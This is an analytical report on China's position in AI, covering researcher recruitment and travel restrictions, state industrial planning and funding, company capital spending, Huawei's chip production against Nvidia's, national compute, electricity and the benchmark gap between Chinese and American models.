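The Chinese government tries to bring researchers home and, increasingly, to keep them there. The Qiming Plan, one of its recruitment programmes, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing. That is a good salary in China but well below what leading American AI companies pay, so the programme is likely to work best on people who have other reasons to return.

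China has long required some scientists and executives of state-owned companies to get permission before going abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported in May that government agencies had extended this requirement to leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026; roughly, "Afraid they'll all run off to America?"), the measures are not a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover.

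Two published sets of rules give officials further powers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes outbound investment rules that, since 1 July 2026, have restricted companies' ability to send technical staff abroad or arrange cross-border training in connection with prohibited exports. Since 15 September, ministries have also been able to stop citizens from leaving China who have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The regulation, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), limits exit bans for obtaining travel documents by fraud to three years, but sets no maximum for bans over technology. The authorities need not tell people they are banned if doing so might affect national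 security.

Bloomberg linked officials' concern to the sale of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, to the American company Meta for $2 billion. The Chinese government later ordered Meta to undo the deal. Requiring permission to travel might discourage another sale like that of Manus. But *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026; roughly, "They fear a technology leak"), an account of Bloomberg's report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, says it might also persuade ambitious researchers to leave before they become important enough for the rules to cover them. Chinese researchers abroad may also hesitate to take a job in China if they could lose the freedom to travel. The latest NeurIPS figures date from December 2025, too early to show either effect.

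### From many researchers to a frontier model

The leading models are still American despite China's lead at NeurIPS, so the number of researchers alone does not determine which country has the best models. One reason is that a frontier model does not require a very large team. The V3 paper lists 148 people in research and engineering, who would be a tiny fraction of China's AI researchers. Once a country has enough people for several such teams, thousands more add little to its best model unless they also have the chips to test their ideas.

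A large pool of researchers makes an unexpected discovery more likely and gives ordinary companies people who can apply AI. Daniel Hook, the head of Digital Science, expects it to produce many new Chinese companies. The number of researchers is therefore a better guide to how widely China will use AI than to how capable its best models will be.

Fewer people have experience with very large training runs than have doctorates, and none of these studies counts them. In such a run, thousands of chips work together for weeks. Equipment breaks, training can become unstable, and a bad decision at the start can waste the whole budget. Engineers learn to handle these problems mainly by working on large runs, so a shortage of chips also limits how many people can learn.

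At least one Chinese team has learned to manage large training runs. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or 2,000 chips running for about eight weeks, and that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. But larger runs bring new problems, and success with V3 does not prove that the same engineers could manage a run ten times the size on less reliable chips.

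Such experience is probably concentrated in a few people at a few companies. Only 31 of DeepSeek's 356 authors appear on all seven papers. The travel limits suggest that Chinese officials also regard some individuals as hard to replace, although they may be at least as worried about what those people know. A country with a huge supply of graduates can still lack people to lead its most difficult projects, and the graduates will matter less if AI systems do more of the research.

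### China's firmest advantage?

Some analysts think talent matters most in the AI competition. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* attributes China's success more to cultural and structural conditions at home than to chips or subsidies, and says people who never left the country develop its frontier AI. Foreign restrictions on chip sales don't prevent Chinese universities such as Tsinghua from training researchers. The Hoover Institution's summary accordingly predicts that export controls will slow China's AI without stopping it.

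The point about teaching is sound, and it means researchers are among the inputs that outsiders are least able to withhold. The rest of the case is weaker. Brookings names DeepSeek and Manus as examples, but DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and the founders of Manus sold it to an American company. Moonshot's founder earned a doctorate in the United States. The Economist calculates that if the trend of the past decade continues, China-based researchers could outnumber American-based ones at NeurIPS by two to one by 2028, but counts of researchers at NeurIPS increasingly miss the staff of the leading American laboratories.

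The United States still benefits greatly from researchers born in China. About 35% of 2025 NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. According to a leaked staff list, half of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory came from China. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, 15% had at least one Chinese degree, though that list includes marketing and design staff as well as researchers. These people would be hard to replace quickly, and many could find similar work in China. If the US government drove them out, it would weaken American laboratories and give Chinese ones the experience of frontier work that they find hardest to get.

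## Can China's institutions organise and pay for AI development?

China can organise and pay for AI development on a very large scale, but its leading companies still spend far less than their American rivals. Private companies pay for most of China's best models. The state gives more support to related areas, such as data centres, chip factories and the use of AI in industry.

### How a national goal becomes a project

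A national goal for AI usually passes through these stages:

1. The legislature approves a Five-Year Plan, most recently in March 2026. Fiscal, monetary and industrial policy must then be consistent with the plan, and central government funds go first to the projects it names, as Jernite and colleagues explain.
2. The State Council sets targets for a particular policy, such as AI Plus.
3. Ministries write programmes for the industries they oversee.
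4. Provinces and cities adapt the programmes and add support of their own.
5. State-owned enterprises, laboratories and private companies do the work, partly with public money.

The plans do not follow a strict order. AI Plus came out in August 2025, seven months before the current plan, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats it as a continuation of the 2017 national AI plan.

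In its opinions on AI Plus, the State Council (2025) calls for using AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. If phones with AI assistants count, China could get most of the way to these targets as people replace their old phones.

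The State Council's tools include government purchasing, state investment, cheaper computing and "pilot bases" where companies can test AI applications. The council also asks for rules that tolerate failed trials. Officials who fear blame for losing public money have a reason to avoid risky projects.

China supports computing in several ways. AI companies that borrow from banks to renew equipment can get an interest subsidy of 1.5% of the loan. The central government speeds up approval of data centres in the places it prefers, and a scheme called "East Data, West Computing" puts many of them in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper. State-owned telecoms companies also rent out computing power. Jernite and colleagues report that China Telecom and China Mobile together took 21.7% of Chinese cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2025.

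### One programme, from document to factory

Several ministries have turned AI Plus into their own programmes. The National Development and Reform Commission (2025), the state planning agency, wrote one for energy with the National Energy Administration. Another, the *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (translated by CSET), covers schools and universities. The manufacturing programme is the easiest to track because it has numerical targets.

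The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other agencies published it in January 2026. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets these targets for 2027:

- three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing;
- 1,000 industrial AI agents;
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets;
- 500 typical uses of AI for other factories to copy;
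- 1,000 "benchmark" companies, which officials will select as examples.

Officials assess how advanced each manufacturer is and advise it on what to adopt. Teams of experts visit industrial parks. Central state-owned enterprises offer their operations as large test sites, and new laboratories and pilot bases work on problems that many factories share. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also encourages local governments to give small companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce the cost of developing and using AI. Local governments don't have to offer them, so a factory in a poor city may get much less help than one in Shenzhen.

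Most of these targets measure what officials and suppliers produce. The government can be sure of meeting its target of 1,000 benchmark companies because it chooses them, and a supplier can release an agent that few factories use. A better measure would be whether factories that adopted AI had fewer defects or lower costs than similar factories that did not.

The best official figure on use so far is from the industry minister, Li Lecheng, who said in March 2026 that more than 30% of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The programme had only just been written by then, so the figure is a baseline for measuring its effect. It also doesn't distinguish factories that run production lines with AI from those that use a chatbot to answer customers. It isn't comparable with the US Census Bureau's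 figures, which cover firms of every size.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of AI institutions in the United States, China and France, distinguishes official announcements, which establish that an agency has a task, from evaluations, which show how the work went. English-language evidence from evaluations is uneven for China. For now, company accounts are a better guide to how far AI has spread.

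Company figures suggest that use is growing fast. Tencent reported more than 10 million daily users of its workplace assistant, WorkBuddy, in its results announcement for the third quarter of 2026. Alibaba's revenue from AI-related cloud products reached 17.9 billion yuan in the same quarter, and had at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters running. Its customers now include carmakers, robotics firms, banks and biotech companies, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (roughly, "Cloud profit doubles, ten billion for Qwen, Alibaba's Q3 capex hits 50.477 billion"). The same article reports that merchants on Alibaba's shopping sites complained that the company's AI tools distorted product images and wrote text they couldn't use.

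It is unclear whether AI Plus caused any of this growth, because companies in countries without such a policy are also buying more AI.

### What the large companies spend

The best public measure of what large companies put into AI infrastructure is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and equipment. This table gives two quarters of 2026, with yuan converted at about 6.7 to the dollar:

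| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 67.8bn yuan ($10.1bn) | 50.5bn yuan ($7.5bn) |
| Tencent | 52.8bn yuan ($7.9bn) | 81.4bn yuan ($12.1bn) |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together | About $172bn | More than $210bn |

Over the six months, Alibaba and Tencent spent about $38 billion, roughly a tenth of what the four American companies spent. The Alibaba figures come from 饶, and the Tencent figures come from Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* and Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. The American total comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the earlier quarter's total is calculated from the growth rate in the same source.

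ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, probably spends more than either. It has discussed raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion in 2026, more than double the year before, and perhaps to $100 billion in 2027, according to 丁 (2026) in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (roughly, "Banks scramble to lend: is ByteDance borrowing nearly 200 billion for AI?"). If it spends $70 billion this year, spread evenly, the three Chinese companies' combined spending is about a fifth of that of the four American companies, which expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, counts five American companies and puts their total at up to $828 billion.

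These figures are only roughly comparable. Capex includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Companies also don't always record capex when they pay for it. In the third quarter, Tencent recorded capex of 81.4 billion yuan but paid 65.1 billion. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices rather than extra computing power. Alibaba cited more expensive chip components as one reason for its higher spending, and Tencent expects equipment prices to stay high through 2027.

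Chinese companies are much smaller than their American rivals, but they are spending heavily for their size. At the end of 2025, the seven most valuable AI companies were all American and were worth more than twice as much as the next 13 together, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Alibaba's capex was 25% of its revenue in the June quarter of 2026 and 19% in the September quarter, and Tencent's was 39%. A common explanation of the gap, that Chinese companies are cautious, is therefore out of date. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*, a commentary using 2025 figures, cites a forecast that Alibaba's capex would average about 15% of its revenue over three years, against 21% for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in 2025.

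Chinese companies also can't buy all the computing power they want. In November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might cut its long-term computing target and its investment plan because governments were changing their rules on computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said restrictions had reduced the advanced computing available to the company and could delay its next model. Low capital spending can therefore result from a shortage of chips as well as a shortage of money, so the spending gap and the chip shortage are not wholly separate weaknesses.

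### Who pays for frontier models

China has an economy of roughly $20 trillion and very high savings, but AI laboratories can spend only the money they are given or lent. The largest companies fund their laboratories mainly with money from their other businesses. ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier, as The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports. In the September quarter, Alibaba's online shopping business made an adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan, while its AI laboratory and apps made an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion.

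These companies can also borrow cheaply. ByteDance sought to borrow $20 billion in 2026, and banks were so eager to lend that it raised the amount to $29.6 billion. The interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above a standard dollar benchmark, lower than on ByteDance's previous foreign loan. 丁 reports that the coordinating banks were Citigroup and JPMorgan, both American. ByteDance isn't short of money, but it is unclear how much of the loan will go to AI, because unnamed people familiar with it told Bloomberg that it was mainly for general corporate purposes.

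Heavy spending has limits. Alibaba's profit fell by 76% in the June quarter, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). In the September quarter its operations brought in 34.5 billion yuan less than it invested, and Wu doesn't expect this to reverse until the second half of 2028. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to help pay for AI.

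Start-ups have no shopping business to fund their AI work. DeepSeek began with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer. Zhipu AI and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave them access to ordinary investors unusually early. By September Zhipu was seeking another $5 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds (loans that investors can exchange for shares), according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026; roughly, "ByteDance's first-half profit falls on higher AI spending"). This is a large sum for a start-up, but Google spends about as much on capital expenditure every nine or ten days.

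Private investors put $9.3 billion into AI companies in China in 2024 and $109.1 billion into those in the United States, according to Stanford University's AI Index. These totals exclude what companies like Alibaba spend on their own data centres and much of the Chinese state's investment.

### Why state money can't simply be added

Governments in China invest in technology largely through "guidance funds". A government puts in some of the money, invites banks, state companies and private investors to add more, and hires managers to choose the investments. The sizes of these funds are often misleading. The national venture capital guidance fund, announced in March 2025, is meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan, but over 20 years and for many technologies besides AI.

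The National AI Industry Investment Fund, the fund most clearly devoted to AI, is much smaller. It was founded in January 2025 and raised 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from state-owned enterprises. Jernite and colleagues found that it mainly invests in AI chips and computing infrastructure, so little of its money reaches the laboratories that train models. They also describe a 500-billion-yuan ($70.3 billion) financing programme from November 2025, but it funds urban renewal as well as technology.

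Adding such sums to private investment would count some of the money twice. Suppose a city's fund puts 100 million yuan into a data-centre company, which borrows another 400 million from a state bank and spends all 500 million on servers. The fund reports 100 million, the bank 400 million and the company 500 million. These figures add up to 1 billion yuan, but the company bought only 500 million yuan of servers.

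Private and state investors also expect different returns. A private investor wants a profit, while a city may accept a lower one to gain jobs, tax revenue or a domestic supplier, and a subsidy may not have to be repaid at all. State money could therefore sustain a company that no private investor would fund, whether or not the company is useful. Comparing the American and Chinese totals reveals little about these effects.

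### What the 1.2 trillion yuan figure means

Chinese officials often say that the country's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. The estimate comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. It covers infrastructure (such as chips and computing), models and the software frameworks for building them, and applications in particular industries.

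Applications made up 55% of the total and the infrastructure layer 38%, according to China Daily (2026). That leaves about 7%, or 84 billion yuan ($12.5 billion), for models and frameworks. Even this figure measures the size of a business rather than a research budget, because "scale" in Chinese industry statistics usually means something close to sales. When a chipmaker sells to a server company, which sells to a cloud provider, the total can include the chip's value more than once.

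So dividing the figure by GDP doesn't give AI's share of the economy. GDP counts value added, which is the value of what each business produces minus what it buys from others. China does publish value added for a broader group of industries. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* covers 126 subcategories, from the manufacture of digital products to digital services, and puts their value added at 10.5% of GDP in 2024.

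The history of the estimate is another reason for caution. In December 2025, CAICT expected the industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan that year, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). The ministry released the same number as an estimate in January, and by March the minister was stating it as fact, but in August Xinhua again called it an estimate. CAICT now says that the industry grew by 40% in 2025. Growth of 40% from its 2024 total of over 900 billion yuan would give at least 1.26 trillion. That is compatible with "more than 1.2 trillion", but the number is evidently rough. Its dollar value also rose, from $172 billion in Caixin's *China’s AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026) to $177 billion in August, because the yuan strengthened.

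### Is central direction an advantage?

American companies have so far committed the most money to AI, and no government ordered them to spend it. China's entire National AI Industry Investment Fund equals about two weeks of Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026. People who think China's institutions can organise and pay for AI development usually argue that a one-party state can commit money on a scale that democracies can't, but for AI this has so far been wrong.

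A better argument is that the Chinese state can wait longer for profits than private shareholders can. American spending on AI depends on shareholders' willingness to wait, and in late October 2026 worries about that spending helped cut about $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies. A Chinese city can keep an unprofitable company for longer. The best example is CXMT, which makes memory chips, a component AI computers need in large quantities. State bodies own roughly half of the company, including the 36.8% held by the city of Hefei. In their 2026 comparison of stock markets, Jernite and colleagues place CXMT first among mainland China's listed companies, as Nvidia is in the United States. Private investors alone probably would not have built it.

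CXMT is also a survivor, and judging industrial policy only by its survivors is misleading. Wuhan backed a chip company, Hongxin, that planned to invest more than 100 billion yuan but ran out of money. The local government took it over in 2020, before it had produced a commercial chip. A fair assessment would weigh the gains from companies like CXMT against the losses from every company like Hongxin, and nobody has published one for AI.

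Data centres show how the waste comes about. When Beijing names a priority, officials in more than 30 provinces and regions all have a reason to start projects that will impress their superiors. In March 2025 Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* that many new AI data centres stood unused, citing Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. Some were built for a kind of demand that never came, or in places too remote for services that need quick answers. That July, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

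Demand has grown greatly since then, so the 80% figure shouldn't be used for 2026. But Tencent can be short of good chips while machines sit idle elsewhere, because a large training run needs thousands of similar chips connected in one place. The manufacturing programme calls for new computing centres to open "in an orderly fashion", and for a national system to monitor computing power and direct work to where there is spare capacity. Such a system can find customers for idle servers but can't turn scattered, mismatched chips into a cluster for training a frontier model.

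Local debt restricts how long cities can keep making these mistakes. In November 2024 the national legislature approved a 10-trillion-yuan plan to help local governments deal with off-the-books debts. Cities struggling with old loans have less to spend on vouchers and new funds, even if Beijing encourages such spending.

Central direction also makes the rules less predictable for companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Five months later they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Investors in Chinese AI companies have to allow for the risk of similar action. Jernite and colleagues also see a benefit, because the campaign against the largest companies and the competition rules that followed were meant to keep markets open to rivals. The top three cloud companies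 take 52% of revenue in China, compared with nearly 82% among American providers. This lower concentration may help explain why so many Chinese companies train large models, but it also leaves each company with less money for its best model.

The US government also puts public money into technology companies, so the contrast with China can be overstated. It awarded the chipmaker Intel large subsidies under a 2022 law and later demanded a 10% stake before it would pay the rest. Its agencies also committed about $7 billion to cloud contracts in the 2022 financial year, mostly with the same few companies that now build AI data centres.

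The state is less visible in frontier AI development. Jernite and colleagues count 16 Chinese organisations that have trained models with at least 100 billion parameters, and mention only one state-owned enterprise among them, China Telecom. This fits what central direction is generally good at. Officials can organise a memory-chip industry or a power grid because others have already built successful ones. With frontier models, even the best researchers disagree about which methods will work, and several companies trying different methods are more likely to find out than a ministry with one plan.

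The government can still influence what those companies buy. According to Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, ByteDance raised its 2026 capex by at least 25% in the spring and spent a larger share of it on Chinese chips, partly to reduce its political risk and partly because Beijing wanted it to. If those chips provide less computing power for the money, ByteDance's models will improve more slowly for a while, so a company concerned only with its next model might have chosen differently. But chipmakers improve by serving demanding customers, so ByteDance's purchases could make China less dependent on foreign chips later.

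## How strong is China in chips, energy and models?

China has plenty of electricity and good models that need relatively little computing power, but it is weak at making AI chips. In 2026, Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six to nine months.

### How an AI chip is made

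An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic dies do the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model's parameters and feed them to the logic dies. Both sit on an interposer, a base with thousands of tiny wires that connect them. China has trouble printing the logic dies, getting enough working ones from each silicon wafer, and making HBM.

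Lithography machines use light to print patterns onto wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Export rules stop ASML from selling them to China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to print finer patterns. Each extra exposure slows production and adds cost and risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models, puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million into the same area. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030, because China's own advanced machines probably won't be ready before then.

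Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to have one. If a wafer has D defects per square millimetre and a die has area A, the share of dies without a defect is about e^(−A×D). Epoch AI's example is a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies worked, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect rate. The same formula gives these results for Huawei's AI chips:

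| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, each of two logic dies | About 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two logic dies | About 665 | 18% |
| A die near the maximum size | 800 | 12% |

SMIC's real yields are secret, and manufacturers can often save a damaged die by switching off the faulty part. But the formula explains why Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950, its 2026 chip, than for the older 910C. Huawei reportedly got many of the 910C's dies from TSMC through a shell company. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, so Huawei gave up some computing power per chip to get more working chips.

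Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. CXMT, the state-backed Chinese memory maker, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Memory is a growing problem for all AI chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the computing performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years in the number formats most relevant to AI, while memory size and speed took more than three years to double.

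The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has influenced how Huawei designs its chips. A model answering a question first processes the whole prompt, which mostly takes calculation. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again for each token. Huawei sells one version of the 950, the PR, for processing prompts, and gives it slower memory that is easier to obtain. The DT version, for writing answers, uses the scarce HBM.

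### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | Late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Computing performance (H100 = 1) | 0.5 | 1 | About 2.5 |
| Peak 4-bit performance, in petaflops | 2 | Not supported | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 4 | About 3.4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | – | $40,000 |

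Huawei's newest chip, the 950, has about half the computing performance of a chip that Nvidia began shipping four years earlier. Huawei's older 910C has about 76% of the Nvidia chip's performance, but the 950 can use faster, less precise number formats, such as 4-bit, that the 910C cannot.

Adjusting for price narrows the difference. The B300 has almost seven times the 950DT's 4-bit performance but only about 3.4 times as much per dollar. The two chips are level in memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei could be competitive for tasks limited by memory bandwidth, such as writing long answers. These figures somewhat overstate Huawei's competitiveness because Nvidia's more mature software gets more work out of each chip.

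Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. The chips in an Nvidia rack can all exchange data at full speed simultaneously, while in Huawei's system, data for distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much congestion slows the system. Epoch AI nevertheless considers large systems the area where Huawei comes closest to Nvidia.

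Huawei's published plans would not close the gap with Nvidia this decade. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. After that, Huawei intends to stack layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. The plan is credible because China has long experience in assembling chips and many of the tools for stacking are outside American export controls. Huawei reports that the method raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54% and cut power use by 41%. But a stacked AI chip is much harder to cool than a stacked phone chip, because it draws hundreds of watts rather than perhaps 10. The first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers of its own.

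### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because chips differ in strength, researchers convert them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak performance. By this measure, the estimates are about 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Even with the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

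The estimate depends on where Huawei gets its memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore use foreign HBM, and these account for about two-fifths of the computing power because the 910C scores higher than the 950. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That figure excludes chips that don't need HBM, such as the 950PR. Including them would raise the 2026 share from about 0.5% to about 2%.

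China's production of AI chips should grow quickly later in the decade. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. By then, the low performance of each chip would limit Huawei more than memory supply would.

Huawei is far behind Nvidia, but some American claims put the gap wider than these estimates do. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that even a hundredfold increase in AI chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase on 2026 production would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is making this year.

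Huawei has put off selling its AI chips around the world because demand in China exceeds what it can supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### China's share of the world's compute

China probably had about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. No government publishes a count, so this figure combines two estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the compute smuggled into China at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the country's total, so the total would be roughly 2 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

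Direct comparisons with the United States give similar results. Dan Wang writes in *America and China*, a Freedom Frequency essay, that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says nine times. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, although some of their chips are in other countries and serve foreign customers.

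All of these figures are rough. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that peak calculation speed is an incomplete measure of what chips can do. The figures also exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) (roughly, "China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Counting rented compute would make China's position considerably better, for as long as China can rent it.

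China's share of world AI compute will fall unless the country obtains many more chips than Huawei can make. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI compute has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that rate continues, China would have to add about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to keep a tenth of the total. Huawei's expected output would cover about a fifth of this, and other Chinese designers would add only a little.

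### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

One large site gives a more concrete picture. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its compute in five steps:

1. They bought satellite images and picked out four buildings with dense cooling equipment, which AI chips need.
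2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours that indicate moving fans. Three buildings appeared to be running, and they expected the fourth to open by December.
4. They matched the opening dates to Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months for installation. This suggested about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
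5. They converted the chips into 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. On 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Tennessee site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to about 5.5%. The fourth step is the weakest, because a satellite can photograph cooling towers but not the chips inside the data centre. But even the top of the range would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

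Comparing China's Horinger site with Colossus 2 overstates the national gap in compute. The United States has seven to nine times China's total, but Colossus 2, its largest site, has about 18 times as much as Horinger, because American companies build much bigger data centres. Horinger has only about 4% of China's estimated compute, and two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it. Large sites matter most for training, though no single model necessarily gets all of Colossus 2, because several companies, including Anthropic, share it.

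Horinger is expected to grow slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, at a total capital cost of $13.3 billion.

### Electricity

China's great advantage is how quickly it can build power supply. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, against 51 in the United States, and called the difference an "electron gap". OpenAI wanted faster approval for American power projects, and much of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which produce their full output only part of the time. Even allowing for that, the difference is large. Yew and Wen argue that the power boom could help China narrow the gap in AI (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026).

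Abundant electricity partly makes up for inefficient chips. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s needs at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and newer Nvidia chips are more efficient. A Chinese company can accept the higher consumption if power is cheap and it can get a new grid connection quickly.

However, power cannot replace missing chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and found a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, though they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. If their figures are right, China has more than 40% of America's data-centre capacity but only a seventh to a ninth of its AI compute. Many data centres in both countries run ordinary servers,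 and the AI chips in Chinese data centres are weaker on average.

China's electricity would therefore matter much more if China could get better chips, or if American companies lacked the electricity to run theirs. *US vs China*, an online comparison of the two countries, says that power constrains the growth of American compute in ways it does not in China. American companies have still kept expanding so far.

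### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

On many public tests, Chinese models are now close to American ones. In early 2023, the best American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test. *US vs China*, quoting Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, now puts the gap at 2.7 points. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would likely match American ones in 2025, while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. The prediction about models was roughly right on benchmarks, and the United States did keep its compute advantage.

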